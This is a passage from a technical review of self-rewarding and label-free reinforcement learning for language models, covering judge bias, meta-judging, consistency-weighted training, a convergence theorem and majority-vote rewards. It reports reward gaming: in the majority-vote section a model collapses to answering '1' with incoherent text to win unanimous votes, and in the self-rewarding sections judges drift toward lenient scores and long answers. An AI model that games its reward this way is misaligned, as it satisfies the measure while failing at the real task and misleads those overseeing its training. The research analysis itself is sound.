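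A judge can also review its own verdict. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, a general request for self-critique worked nearly as well as one that named the bias, which is useful because developers often don't know which bias affects their judge. Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points when the prompt attributed the first verdict to another model instead of to the judge.

None of these prompts would give the model the fact that the capital is Canberra. A reference answer would, and the judge could then compare two texts instead of recalling the fact. Comparing long answers can be difficult, as it was for the small Qwen model that critiqued its own reasoning even when given the correct solution. If the same model writes the reference answer, it may also contain the same mistake.

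## Training the writer and the judge over repeated rounds

A judge's biases do limited damage if a developer uses it to train only one policy. In iterative self-rewarding, the policy from each round of training becomes the judge for the next, so the judge's errors can shrink or grow with each round. Yuan and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2024 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and most later methods try to fix one of its weaknesses.

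### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set had 3,200 requests with good answers. The other had 1,630 examples of judging, each with a request, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. This produced the first model, M1. In each round, a separate model wrote new requests in the style of the human ones. The current model wrote and scored four answers to each request, as described in the first section, and the researchers then used DPO to train it on the best and worst answers.

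M1 produced the training data for M2, and M2 produced the training data for M3. The judge changed only between rounds, because M1 labelled all the pairs before M2's training began.

The pairs were essential, since a simpler method without them brought no clear improvement. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers with perfect scores, it won 29% of comparisons with the ordinary fine-tuned model and lost 30%. Perhaps the model could already write such answers, so copying them changed little, whereas DPO also makes the weak answers less likely.

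### Gains, length and mathematics

The paper counts M1 as the first iteration, so its three iterations contain only two rounds of training on self-judgements.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Chat score for mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
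| Chat score for other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

GPT-4 judged the wins in the first row on 805 requests. M3 scored above Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%). All of these models are now far behind the best, so the figures are mainly evidence that the loop could produce gains.

Answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 may have favoured them for that reason. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend, but people can favour long answers too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* later provided more convincing evidence by repeating the procedure with Llama-3-8B-Instruct while keeping the average length close to 2,000 characters. The length-adjusted win rate still rose from 25.5% to 35.5% over four rounds, so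 longer answers cannot explain all of the benefit.

The training hardly improved the model's mathematics. M3 did slightly better than M1 on the chat test, but its accuracy on school math problems fell by 2.6 percentage points, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo did not improve in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that the Open Assistant requests contained too little reasoning. The rubric may also have contributed, since none of its five criteria explicitly covers whether the answer is correct.

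### Outside information in the loop

Self-rewarding training used much less human data than ordinary RLHF, but it still relied on outside information at several points.

Before the first round, the developers trained the judge on example judgements written by an early fine-tuned model. They kept only the examples whose scores put the answers in the same order as human rankings did. This training raised the judge's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3 points. The test set had only 541 answers, so chance could account for part of the 3-point gain.

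Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the judging examples. The judge gave most answers a 4 and did not always follow the required format, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round, compared with 3,964 in the main experiment. The models still improved, but much less.

The developers also needed human rankings to choose the judging prompt. An alternative prompt, which described the five scores as quality levels instead of points to add up, agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs. The prompt they chose agreed on 65.1% with the same model. This difference is far larger than any improvement the judge made through its own training.

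Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new requests. This probably helped only a little, since it didn't supply the answers. In a small test, M1, M2 and M3 could all write new requests themselves.

Claude 2's comparisons determined when each round of training stopped. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the model's answers to 253 validation requests with those from the previous check. If the model had begun to write worse answers that its own judge scored highly, Claude 2 could have detected this and ended the round. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the loop behaves without an outside check.

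### Why a live judge can improve or drift

Judging is itself an instruction-following task, since the model has to read a rubric, apply it to an answer and report a score in the right format. The new training data for M2 and M3 contained no examples of judging, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models became better judges because they had become better at following instructions in general. A live judge may also grade the policy's new answers better than a frozen judge, because those answers look less and less like the ones the frozen judge was tested on.

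The shared weights can also make an error grow. Suppose M1 gives slightly too much credit to answers with bullet points. M2 learns to write more of them, and its grading may shift in the same direction. If it does, M2 will have a stronger bias than M1 had when it becomes the judge.

In a simplified model, each round multiplies the judge's bias by a factor *g*, so a bias of 0.1 points becomes $0.1\,g^k$ after *k* rounds. With *g* = 0.8, it falls to 0.03 points in five rounds, and with *g* = 1.3 it grows to 0.37. A frozen judge has *g* = 1, so its bias stays at 0.1, although the policy can still learn to exploit it. Better general ability lowers *g*, and training on the judge's own mistakes raises it. Either effect can be larger, and the judge's scores can't be used to tell which, because they contain the same bias.

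### Judging the judgements

Self-rewarding trains the model directly as a writer but only indirectly as a judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds training for the judge. For each request, the program selects the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The model then acts as a meta-judge, reading two of its own judgements of that answer together with the rubric and picking the more accurate one.

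The program runs each comparison in both orders and gives less weight to wins in the position that wins more often. It converts the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and pairs the highest-scoring judgement with the lowest-scoring one. DPO trains the model on these pairs as well as on pairs of answers.

To control length, the program treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good. It picks the shortest answer near the top of the score range as the preferred one and the longest near the bottom as the rejected one. If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and the setting is 0.3, it picks the shortest answer scoring at least 4.5 and rejects the longest scoring at most 4.1.

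The table gives the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo with and without the meta-judge.

| Round | Training on answers only | Training on answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The final difference of 3.9 points is the main evidence for the method, but nearly all of it appeared in the last round, which trained both models on answers alone. Only rounds 1 and 2 included judgement pairs, and after round 3 the two models were less than a point apart. The judge training may have had a delayed effect, but the lead may also come from choosing the checkpoint and length setting separately for each method and round. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, with a margin of error of about two points on each.

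The researchers stopped training the judge because the meta-judge had become biased. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. If one judgement gives an answer 3 and another gives it 5, a meta-judge this biased almost always picks the 5, and DPO then trains the judge to give higher scores. This helps explain the score inflation from 4.1 to more than 4.7 described in the first section. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge chose the one it saw first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

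The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the loop and 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after the four rounds, ending close to where it started. The paper suggests that the model's answers had moved away from the human-written answers in this test. On answers from the original Llama model, the judge's choices of best and worst agreed with GPT-4's 61.7% of the time at the start and 64.5% at the end. But the judge without meta-judge training reached 64.4%, so this test doesn't show a lasting benefit from training the model to judge its own judgements.

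### Consistency between rounds

When two answers are almost equally good, the judge's preference between them is mostly noise, but DPO treats that preference as certain. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between successive judges to detect this noise.

Their judge doesn't write a critique. They found that models with about 7 billion parameters were poor at scoring answers in words, and that training on those scores lowered performance in the first round. Instead, they used the reward implied by DPO:

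$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ is the initial one. The reward is high for answers that training has already made more likely.

In each round, the current model and the previous one rank the same five answers. The consistency rate *C* is the share of pairs that both put in the same order. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight of them, *C* is 0.8. The program averages *C* over all prompts and trains with a mixture of the original labels and reversed ones:

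$$L = -C\log\sigma(m) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The margin *m* measures how much more training has favoured the preferred answer than the rejected one, and σ converts it into a probability. The loss is lowest when σ(*m*) = *C*. If *C* = 0.8, this happens at a margin of log 4, or about 1.4, and the loss rises if the margin grows further. In ordinary DPO, *C* is 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however similar the two answers are.

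Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions about science, social situations and mathematics. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 3 with and without the correction.

| Model | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (before self-rewarding) | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| M2 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| M3 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| M4 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| M5 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
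| M6 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

Plain self-rewarding improved the model for one round and then made it steadily worse. If the experiment had stopped at M3, as Yuan and colleagues' did, the problem would have looked minor. By M6, accuracy on school mathematics had fallen from 78.39% to 59.29%. CREAM prevented the collapse, but its gains stopped after M4.

A possible reason is that the plain judge reversed many of its preferences from one round to the next. The plain M2 and M3 models ranked only 46% of pairs in the same order, slightly worse than chance, compared with 92% for the corresponding CREAM models.

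The weaker Llama 2 benefited less. Plain self-rewarding lowered its score from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.51%. CREAM prevented most of the damage from bad labels, but it could not supply the information in better labels. With an outside reward model that also had access to the correct answers, Llama 2 reached 59.35%.

Wang and colleagues want to stop the model learning from unreliable pairs, but their algorithm uses the same average *C* for every pair in a round, so it softens reliable labels as much as unreliable ones. A measured *C* still worked better than one chosen by hand, which gave 81.29% at M3.

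Wang and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.39 in the first round. Any value below 0.5 gives the reversed labels more weight than the original ones, so the formula, read literally, trained the model slightly against its own judgement, yet accuracy rose. They consider the value acceptable. The low value may be partly an artefact, because in this round the program compares $\log\pi_1 - \log\pi_0$ with $\log\pi_0$ alone. An answer that the initial model finds likely tends to rank low by the first measure and high by the second, so the comparison itself produces some disagreement. In later rounds the average was between 0.81 and 0.92.

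Checking for agreement between rounds also cannot catch an error that the judge repeats every round. A judge that always prefers Sydney to Canberra as the capital of Australia is perfectly consistent on that question. CREAM's judge never exceeded about 70% ranking accuracy, even when its rankings had become very stable.

### Agreement among internal judges

A developer can also compare several judges within the same round. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the model with different learning rates and had each rank the answers. Averaging their rewards gave 81.34% at M3, and taking the lowest gave 80.98%. Both were slightly better than plain self-rewarding and about two points below CREAM. The three models started from the same point and used the same data, so they probably shared most of their errors.

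A single model can also judge its outputs in two ways, by writing a verdict or through the implied DPO reward that CREAM uses. Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, a method from 2025, trains the model to make the two agree. Their agreement is more informative than agreement between three near-copies, because a written verdict can fail in different ways from the implied reward, which is based on a change in log-probability. But both can become wrong and still agree, and in the CREAM experiments the written verdicts of small models were a poor standard for the implied reward to match.

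### Better contrasts and smaller steps

Even an accurate judge has little to teach if all the answers are alike. For each pair, DPO changes the weights in proportion to

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^+) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the answers are nearly identical, the two gradients almost cancel. This becomes more common as the policy improves, because even its worst answers then score well.

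*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) restores the contrast between preferred and rejected answers by using different versions of the model to produce them. Rejected answers come from a past version, while a future version, trained further, helps supply the preferred ones. The method beat ordinary self-rewarding on every model tested. Using only the past version gave a large part of the gain, and the past version mattered more than the future one. This fits the explanation that the model had plenty of good answers but lacked clearly worse ones.

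The method relies on newer models being better than older ones. If a round makes the model worse, the past version's answers may be better, and rejecting them would reinforce the decline. This could happen with the plain models in the CREAM experiment, which declined from M3 onwards. The policy could also learn to avoid the older model's style instead of its mistakes.

In mathematics, the difficulty is that one score covers a whole solution. Process-based Self-Rewarding, another method from 2025, has the model compare alternative next steps and trains it on the resulting pairs of better and worse steps. The paper reports gains on several mathematics benchmarks, where the original loop gained little. Comparing steps gives the judge less to read and assigns credit more precisely, but the judge still has to recognise a wrong step. The small models in the section on credit assignment often missed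 wrong steps even when given the correct solution.

### A theorem about repeated rounds

In experiments, the loop works for a few rounds and sometimes collapses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when repeated rounds should succeed. The self-reward in this account is the log-probability that the current model assigns to an answer, $r_t(y) = \log\pi_t(y)$, so each round is a step of the sharpening described earlier.

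For each prompt *x*, let $y_t^*$ be the answer that the model in round *t* considers most likely. Fu and colleagues measure how unsure the initial model is by

$$\kappa_0 = E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. A single round can provably fail when $\kappa_0$ is large. On some problems, the chance that the trained model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less is at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where *n* is the number of training examples per round and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce.

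The main theorem covers *T* rounds and makes four assumptions:

- The ideal result of each update is among the models that training can produce.
- The most likely answer has a probability of at least *c* on every prompt and in every round, including the start.
- The log-probability of the most likely answer exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ.
- The penalty for moving away from the current model is weak, with a weight of at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

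Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance that the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is bounded by

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Both terms fall at least as fast as one over the square root of *n*, so four times as much data cuts the bound at least in half. Only the last term depends on the initial model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

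With *n* = 1,000,000, *c* = 0.01, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and $\kappa_0$ = 100, the bound is 0.40 after one round, 0.22 after two and 0.20 in the limit. The initial model's influence has almost disappeared by the second round, but the bound has only fallen by about half.

Repetition can improve the bound by a factor of two at most. Since *c* is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, the initial model gives its most likely answer a probability of at least *c* on every prompt. Therefore $\kappa_0 \le 1/c$, and the term for the initial model is never larger than the permanent term $\sqrt{1/(nc)}$, even after one round. The paper emphasises a case in which a very poor start dominates the error and later rounds remove it, but this contradicts the paper's own definition of *c*. Leaving the initial model out of the definition would allow that case, but the theorem would still assume that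 every later model is reasonably confident, which is much of what the theorem is meant to explain.

The assumptions also fit short answers better than long ones. If each token in the most likely 300-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $2\times10^{-14}$. The bound is then uninformative unless *n* exceeds about $5\times10^{13}$, but Yuan and colleagues trained on a few thousand pairs per round.

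The weak penalty allows a very large update. In the notation used earlier for sharpening, *b* is at least about $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples, *b* is about 100, and an answer that starts out twice as likely as another should become $2^{101}$ times as likely after one ideal update. That update alone would put almost all of the model's probability on its most likely answer. In the theorem, further rounds overcome the errors of learning from a limited sample.

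More importantly, the theorem doesn't measure the true quality of answers. Under its definition, a model succeeds when it becomes confident in the answer it already favours, so a model that says "Sydney" 80% of the time succeeds by saying it 99% of the time.

A written judgement can break this pattern, because a judge may give its model's most common answer a low score. Self-Rewarding Language Models uses written judgements in the hope that this can happen, so the theorem doesn't explain its results. The theorem also doesn't cover CREAM's reward, which subtracts the initial model's log-probability and so measures what training has changed. A comparable theorem for a written judge would have to assume something about how the judge's scores relate to quality in every round, such as the positive covariance described in the earlier section.

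### Frozen and live judges compared

The best direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy on the same prompts, one with a judge frozen at M1 and the other with a judge that changes each round. None of the experiments above does this, but several give partial evidence.

| Experiment | Fixed outside judge | Live self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, one round, length-adjusted wins | 24.6% | 27.9% |
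| CREAM experiments, Llama 3, two rounds | 82.12% | 80.71% |
| CREAM experiments, Llama 2, two rounds | 59.35% | 40.08% |

The first fixed judge was Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters. According to the paper, it may have done badly because it favours long answers. The fixed judge in the CREAM experiments also used the correct answers, so its advantage comes partly from better information. These results show that the source of a judge's information can matter more than whether the judge changes, but they don't show how a frozen copy of the policy would have performed.

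The judges' measured accuracy suggests that a frozen copy of the judge might have done nearly as well in the successful experiments. In Yuan and colleagues' work, the judge's agreement with people rose only 3 points between M1 and M3. In the plain self-rewarding run of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the policy's win rate rose by ten points over four rounds even though the judge's agreement with people fell from 63.2% to 61.5%.

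There is also evidence for updating the judge. Self-Guide's judge gave more useful guidance late in training than early, and the frozen judge in *RLSR*'s closed loop may eventually have limited the policy's progress. Updating the judge probably helps most when it starts out weak and something outside the loop keeps correcting it. Kimi K2, which a later section covers, updates its judge using tasks with checkable answers.

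Even if a frozen judge is no more accurate than a live one, it scores by the same standard in every round, so a developer can measure its errors once and compare later policies on one scale. With a live judge, a rise in score from 4.1 to 4.7 may come from better answers or a more lenient judge. The developer can tell which by having each new version of the judge score a fixed set of old answers. If those scores rise, the judge has become more lenient. If its ranking of the answers moves away from human rankings, it has become less accurate, and reverting to an earlier judge is safer than running another round.

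## Rewards from confidence or agreement instead of a critique

Small models are often poor at judging answers in words, as the CREAM experiments showed, so some developers compute the reward without a written judgement, using either how often the policy's answers agree or the probabilities it assigned while writing them. These rewards count as self-critique only in a loose sense, because the model never evaluates whether an answer is good. They require very little extra computation, since GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt and the policy computes the probabilities as it writes.

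### Three formulas

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, rewards agreement. The policy writes *N* answers to a problem, the program extracts the final result $a(y)$ from each, and the most common result serves as the label:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[a(y) = \hat a], \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a(y_i) = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

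Intuitor, also from 2025, rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here *U* gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Other methods reward low entropy, where the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$ is high when the policy is undecided:

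$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

The two confidence rewards are similar but not interchangeable. The table gives their values at a single position for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −1.39 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 99.7%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 3.80 | −0.02 |

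The entropy reward cannot rise above zero, so a policy that already gives one token a 97% probability can gain little more reward. Self-certainty has no upper limit, and it almost doubles between the last two rows even though the policy would choose the same token nearly every time in both.

### A vote that is right and a vote that is wrong

Suppose a problem's correct result is 12, and the policy only ever gets 12 or 15. The policy writes eight solutions. The program rewards the solutions that reach the majority result, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages as in the first section.

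| Votes | Advantage of each "12" | Advantage of each "15" |
|---|---|---|
| Five for 12, three for 15 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Three for 12, five for 15 | −1.29 | +0.77 |

The advantages depend only on the count, so a wrong majority trains the policy exactly as hard as a right one.

In the second case, suppose the policy's underlying probabilities are 62.5% for 15 and 37.5% for 12, the correct answer. Under the idealised training used earlier, with strength *b* and a fixed label of 15, the probability of 12 falls to 18% at *b* = 1, 7.5% at *b* = 2 and 1.1% at *b* = 4. In practice, the program takes a new vote each time it returns to the problem, so 12 can occasionally win. When its probability is 37.5%, it wins an outright majority of eight votes about 14% of the time, but at 7.5% it does so only about once in 9,000 times. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, as training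 on majority votes proceeds, the probability of the policy's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

If each problem behaved independently in this way, accuracy would approach the share of problems on which the majority answer was right at the start. A model that is right on half of its attempts, but whose majority answer is right on 70% of problems, would end at 70%. In actual training, final accuracy has been both above and below the predicted level.

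### Early gains and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 solutions to each. They trained on three collections of mathematics problems and tested on three sets of competition problems.

When the model trained on MATH or past problems from the AIME competition, voting did about as well as the correct answers. At its peak, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on the test problems with all three collections. On the third collection, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy under voting at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. The model trained on correct answers kept improving, and the peak under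 voting was about 75% of that model's final accuracy.

Accuracy fell as the self-reward suddenly jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text and the result "1". This earned the maximum reward because all 32 solutions agreed. At 16 problems per step, accuracy peaked before the model had seen the whole collection once, so repeated problems cannot explain the collapse.

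Here the policy learned one answer that wins the vote on every problem, whereas in the example it only settled on a wrong answer it already favoured for that problem. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this happens sooner on hard problems because giving consistent answers is much easier for the model than solving them.

They tested several ways to prevent the collapse. Stopping early worked well, and known answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Training on only the easiest third of the problems avoided the collapse for three passes over the data and reached about the same accuracy as training on all the problems using the correct answers. They could identify the easy problems by the original model's success rate or, without labels, by the size of the majority among its answers. On this subset the self-reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left the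 model little to gain from further agreement.

Taking all the votes from the original model before training also kept the run stable. The labels are then fixed, as with a frozen judge, so the policy gains nothing by answering "1" to everything.

Other experiments found that stability depends on the model and the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several models for longer, with eight answers per prompt. Majority voting remained stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, and self-certainty collapsed even in that setting after about 200 steps. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of rewards from internal feedback, also reports early gains followed by decline.

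Confidence rewards and majority voting also differ in the damage a collapse does. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), confidence rewards concentrate the policy's probability on a very small set of tokens, and a collapse in mathematics training also affects programming and general knowledge. After a collapse under majority voting, scores on those other tasks were about the same as before. The model had mainly learned to put a consistent wrong result in the answer box, and its reasoning stayed largely orderly. Shafayat and colleagues saw incoherent text, which is harder to reconcile with this, though their run may have gone further past the point of collapse.

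### How far these rewards scale

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on agreement and confidence in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Scores rose and then fell under all of these rewards. The timing of the collapse depended more on the original model than on the training settings. The researchers' theory explains the pattern as sharpening, which helps only while the model's confidence matches correctness.

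He et al. propose using the timing of the collapse to test how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. A developer could run the test on several candidate models without labelling any data, then pay for labels only for the most promising one.

They also found that training on a small, specialised set of problems avoids collapse, even if the model's initial preferences on those problems are all wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, without answers, and then tested it on them. The model's answers to each problem soon all matched, so the advantages were all zero and training effectively stopped. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model towards agreement.

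This stability doesn't make the answers right, since a model that stops learning after settling on 30 answers keeps any mistakes among them. He and colleagues see more potential for growth in rewards that use a real difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking the solution. They report that this kind of self-verification improved steadily without the same collapse, but describe the evidence as preliminary.

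### Why many wrong votes can cancel

The example with 12 and 15 follows one problem in isolation, but a training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to shared weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this makes wrong votes much less harmful than they appear in the example. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on a problem came from that problem's own update.

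The combined effect of the errors then depends on whether they change the weights in the same direction. If 64 wrong votes have unrelated effects on the weights, their combined effect is only about 8 times that of a single wrong vote, because the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. If all 64 change the weights in the same direction, the combined effect is 64 times that of a single wrong vote.

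To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that different rewards would produce from the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base answers. The last column compares the direction of each expected update with that of the update from correct labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the update points away from the one from correct labels.

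| Reward | Wrongly rewarded answers | Match with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, some flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Answer length | – | −0.42 |

The value of 1.01 is due to sampling error. The first two rows have the same error rate, but only the errors that follow a shared rule change the direction. Self-certainty has a milder form of this problem because it favours confident answers on every prompt. Its match rose to 0.97 when the researchers controlled for length.

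Training on majority votes can therefore correct some of the majority's mistakes. The majority answer from the original Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes for other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as a fresh sample of answers would produce by chance. Wilson and colleagues also cite a TTRL result in which the majority of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% after it. Neither result fits the simple prediction that training can only bring a model up to the accuracy of its original majority answers.

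Correct labels still worked better than voting. On a set of 500 problems, voting raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from correct labels. But it raised the accuracy of the majority answer by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 from correct labels. Most, but not all, of the benefit from voting was therefore sharpening.

The run was also short, at 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256). Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen 6,400 by step 400, when its accuracy was near its peak. Over nine of the steps, the errors were already building up slightly faster than unrelated errors should. Wrong votes cancelled early in training, but the model could still collapse later, because answering "1" to everything is an extreme case of an error that pushes the same way on every problem.

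The two groups disagree about whether the votes should come from the original model or the current one. Shafayat and colleagues got comparable accuracy and more stability with the original model's votes. Wilson and colleagues found that these votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced far less of the correct update. Learning from the original model's votes may therefore be slower, at least in some settings.

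### Gains from meaningless rewards

A rise in test scores does not prove that the model learned from its votes or its confidence. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, raised some models' scores in mathematics. The models that improved included Qwen models, which most of the experiments above used. Wilson and colleagues, who trained only a Qwen model, acknowledge this limitation.

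A random reward can help even though, on average, it favours no answer over another. In the gradient comparison, it had essentially no match with correct labels at any batch size. One possible cause is that PPO and GRPO limit the ratio between a token's new and old probability in each update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Training might then strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do, which would raise the model's score if it has a good habit that it follows inconsistently, such as working through a calculation in steps.

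The obvious control is to train the same model on the same prompts with a random reward, given to the same share of answers as the self-reward. Suppose a model starts at 50% accuracy and reaches 70% with majority voting, 64% with random rewards and 75% with correct labels. Random rewards account for 14 of the 20 points gained with majority voting, so the votes themselves add 6 points, compared with the 11 that correct labels add over random rewards. Without the control, all 20 points would be attributed to the votes.

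A second control should reward only the required answer format, because that alone raised scores in some of the experiments described earlier. The experiment should also include a model from another family, in case the gain depends on a peculiarity of Qwen's original training. Some test problems should be written after that training, in case the model has memorised the solutions. The random marks in RELC's detoxification test served a similar purpose. Without such controls, a result like Shafayat and colleagues' doubling of accuracy shows that the training worked, but not how much of the improvement came from agreement.

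### Agreement, a yes-or-no judge and comparative evidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) compared a reward based on agreement with rewards based on two kinds of judgement, on tasks where people's meaning is often ambiguous. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with each reward, using GRPO, four answers per prompt and the same small bonus for correct formatting.

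One reward went to the answer that the policy gave most often. For free text, it went to the response that a frozen copy of the policy chose as most consistent with the others. The other reward came from a frozen copy that was given one answer at a time and replied only yes or no.

The third reward, comparative evidence, used a frozen copy in two stages. For each pair of different answers, it wrote claims that would be more likely to hold if one answer were right than if the other were. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, a useful claim is that the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen copy then checked each claim against the video or text without seeing the candidate answers, and could reply "unknown". An answer's score was the share of supporting claims that held minus the share of opposing claims that held:

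$$V(a) = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{t \in T^+_a} z(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{t \in T^-_a} z(t)$$

Here $z(t)$ is 1 if claim $t$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, $T^+_a$ and $T^-_a$ are the sets of claims for and against answer $a$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the number of claims in each set. If three of four supporting claims hold and one of four opposing claims does, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The answer with the highest score earned the reward, regardless of how often the policy had given it.

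The table shows the average of three training runs. The tasks were to explain people's intentions in videos, recognise a speaker's sentiment, detect humour, and follow preferences a user had expressed earlier in a conversation.

| Reward | Intentions | Sentiment | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Agreement | 56.8 | 66.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 |
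| Yes-or-no judgement | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
| Comparative evidence | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

Direct judgement scored slightly higher than agreement on every task, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Both made the model worse at detecting humour. Comparative evidence scored highest on every task, although its lead on intentions was also within the variation between runs.

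Ong and colleagues did not include a random reward. The two weaker methods partly make up for this, because they show that training with this set-up doesn't raise the scores by itself. A fairer comparison would also have given the yes-or-no judge more computing time. It replied in one word, without the written reasoning that often improves a verdict, whereas comparative evidence used several claims per comparison. Going from 1 to 12 claims raised the accuracy of the combined verdict from 54% to 69% on sentiment and from 56% to 66% on humour.

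Ong and colleagues also emphasise that comparative evidence can correct the frozen judge's mistakes. It overturned 43% of them on humour and 50% on sentiment. But choosing at random between two answers would overturn about half of the mistakes and half of the correct verdicts, so the accuracy of the combined verdict is a better test of whether the comparative evidence helps.

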